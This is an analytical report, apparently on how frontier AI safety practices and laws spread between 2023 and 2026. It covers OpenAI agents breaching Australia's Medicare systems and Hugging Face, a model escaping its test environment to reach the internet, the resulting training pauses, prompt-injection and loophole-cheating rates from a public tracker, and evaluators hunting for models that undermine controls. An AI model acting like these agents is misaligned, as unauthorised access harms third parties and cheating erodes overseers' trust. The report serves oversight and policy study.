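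Even governments that would all benefit from strict rules may wait for each other to act. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have a developer whose training and testing cause $1 billion of damage a year, and controls that would prevent all of it would cost each country $300 million. If all the damage fell at home, as with the factory, either government would gain $700 million by acting alone.

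Now suppose only a quarter of the damage from each developer falls at home, a quarter in the other country and half in the rest of the world. A country that acts alone spends $300 million to save its own residents $250 million, so it loses $50 million, while the other country saves $250 million at no cost. If both act, each saves $500 million at a cost of $300 million, for a net gain of $200 million. Each therefore prefers a joint rule to no rule, but would do best if only the other country had to follow it. The rest of the world would save $1 billion under a joint rule, but it has no frontier developer to regulate.

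A joint rule would therefore need a way to check that both countries comply, which is why FATF members review one another. For AI, that could mean letting foreigners inspect a developer's most sensitive systems, as with the import rules discussed earlier.

### Whether released products matter more

Released products probably still cause most of the harm from AI. They have far more users than internal models, and criminals can access them. As far as is known, the breaches of 2026 did little damage beyond the cost of investigating them and repairing the systems. Governments with few experts could reasonably start with the products their residents use.

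That is a good argument about priorities, but a weaker one for leaving training unregulated. Rules on a product's safeguards don't apply to an internal agent that lacks those safeguards, and developers can use their most capable models before anyone can buy them. The damage in Australia may also have been limited partly by luck, since the agent was looking for statistics. Nobody seems to have published a count comparing harm from internal and released models, and any such count would depend heavily on what developers had noticed and disclosed.

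### Australia's inquiry

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw the message the next day. Information Age found from documents tabled in parliament in November that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. An early briefing for ministers said the breach had no regulatory implications.

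The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) describes a parliamentary hearing on 6 October at which Kwon apologised. He said that OpenAI had delayed notifying those affected because it wanted to establish more of the facts first, but that it would notify people immediately in future. He said it was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He supported compulsory reporting of breaches, which the government is considering. The government has also set up a taskforce and plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027.

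Unlike the EU's AI Act, a reporting law could apply whenever an agent caused harm in Australia, even if the developer had never sold anything there. But it would depend on the developer noticing the breach, and it wouldn't determine how the developer ran its tests. Australia could enforce it more easily against OpenAI, which has an Australian team, than against a developer with no business in the country. The government also has reasons to be cautious, because it wants American AI companies to invest and Washington criticised its earlier rules for technology platforms.

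### Pauses and safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI changed its practices faster than any government changed the law. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety during its two-week training pause in August. In September it paused training again after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The second pause covered internal use of its frontier models as well as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on tasks it attempts.

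OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had restricted internet access, used other agents to search for ways out of its test environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood Research had verified this.

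The breaches have also been expensive for OpenAI, which said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for further incidents. That would come to over $180 million in a year. Costs like these give a developer a reason to prevent the next breach, even though most of the possible victims are strangers. But OpenAI decided for itself what to fix and how long to pause, and its pauses didn't bind any other developer.

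In September OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks that aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

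Requiring safety cases would be a pure process standard, because the requirement would apply even if the developer never sold the model. It would also fill much of the gap that the AI Act leaves. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. If developers assessed their own cases, the standard would have the same weakness as an ISO certificate, since each developer would decide how much risk was acceptable.

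OpenAI's support for compulsory documents and incident reports fits Vogel and Kagan's account of firms that run clean plants and want their competitors to bear the same costs. OpenAI may also want to repair its reputation, having just apologised for a breach. Either motive could help produce a law, but neither guarantees that the law would require more than OpenAI already does.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

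The United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to set up an emergency channel. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then America's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Anthropic's Mythos, which alarmed both governments, revived interest in an emergency channel in 2026.

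In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the American statement calls the technology "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

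The channel's usefulness will depend on which incidents count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would likely trigger it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects both governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like Medicare's would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

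The channel has none of the FATF's common standards for companies, reviews of each country's laws or penalties for laxity. Developers' pledges to admit outside evaluators are voluntary, as is their accord with the White House. The harm has crossed borders, but so far developers have made the main changes in how they train and test models unilaterally. A few months is too short to rule out Simmons's prediction, since the FATF appeared at least three years after the United States made money laundering a crime. The United States has no strict AI rule for other countries to match, which is stronger evidence that an AI equivalent of the FATF is not close.

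The channel might still lead indirectly to a shared process rule. Triolo points out that each government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of, so both would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government.

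## How frontier safety practices spread from 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers began making public safety commitments in 2023, so there are now more than three years of evidence on which practices other developers adopted. The theory of trading up and two rival explanations make predictions about which practices would spread.

### What each explanation predicts

If AI follows the pattern of cars and steel, practices that customers can find in a released model, such as refusals and filters, should have spread first. Costly practices inside the company, such as weight security and pauses in training, should have lagged, or developers should have dropped them once they became inconvenient. Commitments about how a developer works should have spread mainly where a law or a large buyer demanded them. (As argued earlier, a developer can cheaply give different customers different filters. That affects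 whether it applies a filter everywhere, while the prediction here is about whether other developers adopt filters at all.)

Developers may instead copy whatever is cheap and earns good publicity. Published policies should then spread quickly even though customers cannot check them, and expensive safeguards should spread slowly even if customers can see them. Or developers may respond to alarming incidents, in which case new practices should cluster in the months after each incident, with few in between.

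Some practices can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. Weight security, for example, is both hidden and expensive, so a lag in its adoption would fit the theory of trading up and the explanation based on cost equally well. Safety frameworks are a more useful test because publishing one costs little and attracts attention, while most of its contents concern conduct inside the company.

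### Promises made in Washington, Seoul and Beijing

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) describes the first large set of promises, which companies made in 2023. They made eight commitments, including to test their models, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models can do. Anthropic published the first safety framework that same year. The UK government encouraged other companies to publish their policies, arguing that this would help good practices spread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the frameworks that followed.

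| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make commitments to the White House |
| September 2023 | Eight more join them, and Anthropic publishes its framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| July 2024 | Apple joins the White House commitments |
| August 2024 | METR compares three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
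| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies sign commitments of their own |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve frameworks |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | METR still counts twelve, and New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit evaluators, and six companies sign an accord with the White House |

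The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and most of the nine frameworks that METR (2025) added to its comparison in March came out around that deadline. No law yet required a framework, and no customer could check whether a developer followed one. Low cost and publicity therefore explain this spread well, and trading up does not. Ball (2025) expected the leading firms' practices to become a benchmark for the industry, and for a while they did.

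The spread then stopped. Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. A public promise with a deadline was thus enough to get a frontier safety framework from 12 of the 20 companies.

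Three of the missing companies are Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba were also among the signatories of the December 2024 commitments, which a Chinese industry alliance organised. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework for frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no company framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, as Zhipu now calls itself. Chinese developers work under binding national rules and have less of a tradition of publishing their own policies, so a count of public frameworks may understate what they do on safety.

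### What the frameworks contain

METR recorded which elements appeared in the twelve frameworks at the end of 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Weight security | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
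| Efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

In developers' written frameworks, practices that customers can't see had spread almost as widely as those they can. Weight security appears in all but one framework, and almost as many developers set conditions for halting development as for halting a release.

Frontier safety frameworks differ widely in what they promise, though. Cohere's and Nvidia's put more weight on risks in particular fields than on catastrophe, and Cohere's list of risks includes insecure code and illegal discrimination. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found that the median was about 18%, while a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would reach 54%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. Developers had copied the form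 of the document much more than its best contents, as one would expect if they wanted the publicity without much burden.

### How far companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. OpenAI met 83% of the indicators and Apple met 13%. The average across companies was 53%.

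Many of the 16 companies hardly develop models of their own, so the last column shows the average score of just the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% |
| Testing by simulated attack | 35% | 67% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% |
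| Weight security | 17% or 23% | 44% |

(The paper gives both figures for weight security. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, since the introduction lists it among the companies that scored zero, while the results table gives it full marks.)

Of the eight commitments, companies scored highest on marking AI-made audio and images, at 92%. Many received credit automatically because their models produce neither, but the eight companies whose models do still averaged 84%. These marks are part of what the customer receives, so the result slightly favours the theory of trading up.

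Of the four commitments in the table, companies in both groups did best on public reporting and worst on weight security. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. Both the theory of trading up and the explanation based on low cost would predict this order.

However, the scores may exaggerate the gap in practice. Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments that required publication, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing too much about security could weaken it. They also point out that at least one company satisfied each security indicator from public documents, so the others could probably disclose more.

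The comparison also rests on small numbers. The six Forum members together scored 12 of 18 possible points on testing and 8 on weight security, a difference of four judgements. The two researchers who scored the companies initially disagreed on about a quarter of all judgements, and the whole team then settled those disagreements by discussion.

The study also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. If those companies were already doing most of what they promised in 2023, signing required little change.

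### Grades in July 2026

The Future of Life Institute later graded nine companies. The averages below use a scale from 0 points for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Companies with an F | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | 0 | 1.6 |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | 2 | 1.3 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | 2 | 1.2 |
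| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | 4 | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | 4 | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | 6 | 0.4 |

Information sharing ranks first. Current harms ranks second and is the domain closest to a product standard, since it relies largely on how released models perform in safety tests. Existential safety, which covers most of the internal controls and research on keeping advanced AI under human control, ranks last. This order is close to what we would expect if low cost and publicity drove the spread of practices, and only slightly further from what we would expect from trading up. But small gaps between the averages mean little, because different reviewers graded different domains using their own weights.

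The Future of Life Institute also gives examples of practices that lag inside companies. None of the nine companies had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its models only after a period of broad internal use.

### Released models still differ widely

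The theory's firmest prediction is about how released models behave, which any customer can test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker of such tests that the company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. In one test, attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model has to process. They succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight Nvidia model. Another test measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole in its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

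So even where customers can observe safety, developers have not converged, which suggests that visibility alone spreads a practice only slowly. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that publishing the results will start a "race to the top". The lack of convergence is consistent with Vogel's mechanism, which starts with a large market that excludes products below some standard, because the EU's AI Act sets no maximum rate for either kind of failure.

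Disclosure has not spread steadily either. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score on an academic index of developers' transparency fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to its 2023 level of 37. The researchers had added new criteria and new companies, some with low scores, which explains part of the fall. Companies also disclosed less about training data, computing power and how people use their models. Publishing such facts takes little work but can help a competitor or a copyright lawyer, so how easily a company can adopt a practice depends on these risks as well as the work involved. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher, perhaps because transparent companies were more willing to sign.

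### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted by METR. The framework must cover dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects whistleblowers. These are mostly process standards. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

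The law made voluntary frameworks compulsory, but each developer still writes its own and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law therefore has some of the weakness of an ISO certificate, although a developer that ignores its own framework now risks a penalty.

California, New York and Illinois have different connections to frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California, so the state is regulating production on its own territory. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, where several of them have offices and all have customers. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois, so the influence of its law, SB 315, depends mainly on developers' customers there. This makes Illinois more like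 the EU, which imposes duties on production when a developer sells there.

Complying with another state's law costs little if the duties match. A developer that has written a framework for California can use much of it in New York and Illinois. SB 315 adds outside audits, but an audit of how a developer protects its weights would help people everywhere. So one small state could have a wide effect if developers would rather pay for the audit than leave its market.

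In June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 became law, Bommasani and colleagues noted that legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering bills that combined published safety protocols with annual outside audits. New York's legislature passed its bill, the RAISE Act, that same month. This order of events doesn't support the conclusion that the two states copied SB 53. California had passed an earlier bill with audits, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The three states' laws therefore drew on some of the same earlier proposals. The clearest copying was in the amendments New York's governor negotiated before signing the RAISE Act in December 2025, which brought it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027.

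The law's main duty, publishing a safety framework, started as a company practice. Developers had been doing it for two years before California required it. Companies that already had frameworks lost little by accepting the duty and could expect it to bind competitors that had none.

There is little sign so far that the laws have made more companies publish frameworks. By June 2026, five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had frameworks. All five were American, and METR had already counted them in March 2025. They had published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached, which fits the prediction that law spreads process commitments, but only in the sense that existing frameworks became more detailed. Mistral, a French company that had signed the Seoul commitments, still had no public framework. Companies' duties under EU law are largely to the AI Office, so these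 counts would miss a framework that Mistral showed only to regulators.

California has taken OpenAI to court. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer's home state can take legal action over conduct that never reached a customer, which would be much harder for a foreign country where the developer sells its products.

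### Pledges to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is the best evidence for the prediction that developers withdraw costly internal commitments. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Under version 3.0, it would only consider a pause, and its decision would depend partly on competitors.

The Future of Life Institute found that three other developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or abandoned their pledges. All four were among the eight developers whose frameworks, according to METR, included conditions for halting development. Axios interpreted the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

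A developer that fears losing its lead has an understandable reason to make its pledge conditional. But if each of three developers will pause only after the other two have, none will pause. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support. But none offered to go first, and each wanted companies in several countries to stop together on terms that everyone could verify.

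OpenAI paused some of its training twice in August and September, even though it had weakened its written pledge. This followed breaches by its own agents, and the shock of those breaches explains the pauses better than the framework does.

Anthropic's new policy retreated on some points, but the AI Safety Index credits it with outside reviews of the company's risk reports and its compliance with its own procedures. Reviews cost much less than stopping a training run, and they are easier to publicise.

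### Evaluators inside the companies

Giving outside evaluators access to a developer's internal systems is almost purely a process practice. Customers can't tell from the model whether it was done, and the developer has to show outsiders its most valuable secrets. Under the theory of trading up, this practice should lag, yet two rival developers adopted versions of it within about two months.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally binding. By 15 October METR had begun work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company was using SecureBio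 and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked.

OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them during training and internal use as well as in tests. This is much more than the six days on site, in total, that researchers from METR and Redwood Research got after the Hugging Face breach.

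OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the evaluators see. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI did agree that Apollo may publicly explain these limits, so readers should at least be able to judge how much Apollo's findings cover. METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

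The evaluators' main argument is a version of the detection test. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would gain work if developers accepted this argument, but the breach did involve an unreleased OpenAI model.

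The developers' reasons for agreeing are less clear. Both had disclosed breaches by their own models that summer, which fits the explanation based on shocks. Rivalry probably mattered too, since Altman made his promise in response to Amodei's. The government had also asked for outside assessment but had not legally required it. Zvi notes that OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise, which would suit a company that preferred to be judged by the easier commitment.

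### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices visible in the released model spread first | All twelve frameworks promise safeguards on released models, and companies scored best on marking AI-made audio and images | Eleven also promise weight security, and released models still behave very differently | Weak support |
| Costly internal practices lag or developers withdraw them | Four developers weakened pause pledges, and weight security scored lowest | Anthropic and OpenAI admitted evaluators in 2026 | Mostly right |
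| Process commitments spread mainly where law or a buyer demands them | Frameworks became fuller as legal deadlines approached | Twelve developers published frameworks before any law required it | Wrong for publication, still open for practice |
| Developers copy what is cheap and public | Frameworks spread quickly, and companies scored much better on public reporting than on weight security | Transparency scores fell in 2025, and eight Seoul signatories did not publish the promised framework | Best fit up to 2025 |
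| Developers act after shocks | OpenAI's pauses and both developers' access for evaluators followed breaches | Frameworks followed a summit deadline, and Anthropic's retreat followed no comparable incident | Best fit for late 2026 |

The part of the third prediction about purchasing has barely been tested. As an earlier section showed, buyers ask mainly about their own data and rarely about production practices, so developers have had little demand to respond to.

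These conclusions rest on very few companies. If two of the twelve developers with frameworks had not published them, the share of Seoul signatories that kept the promise would have fallen from 60% to 50%. The leading developers are also not independent of one another. Several have their headquarters within an hour's drive of each other, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the Frontier Model Forum publishes technical advice for its members on carrying out such commitments. METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and now counts them. A practice may therefore spread because the same people keep meeting, even without market pressure, publicity or accidents.

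The twelve frameworks appeared before any law required them, but the EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California's legislature had passed SB 1047 the same year. A developer that published a framework in February 2025 may have been preparing for a legal requirement it expected, or hoping to influence what would be required. If so, law did spread the frameworks, even though it did not yet apply. European governments seem to have prepared in much the same way for the directive on large combustion plants.

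Nearly all the data also come from the developers. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published, and the AI Safety Index depends on official statements being true. The studies are not fully independent either, since the index's safety framework indicators come from SaferAI, whose ratings were described earlier. If developers disclose flattering practices more readily than unflattering ones, all these measures will be too high, and the error will be largest for practices that outsiders can't inspect.

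Over the next year, evaluators' access may provide a clearer test of why safety practices spread and whether they last. Google, Meta and xAI signed the same accord as Anthropic and OpenAI. If those three give evaluators similar access without first suffering a public breach, government pressure or rivalry would explain the practice better than shocks. If Anthropic and OpenAI narrow access once attention fades, that would support the older prediction that burdensome internal practices don't last unless someone outside the company can insist on them.
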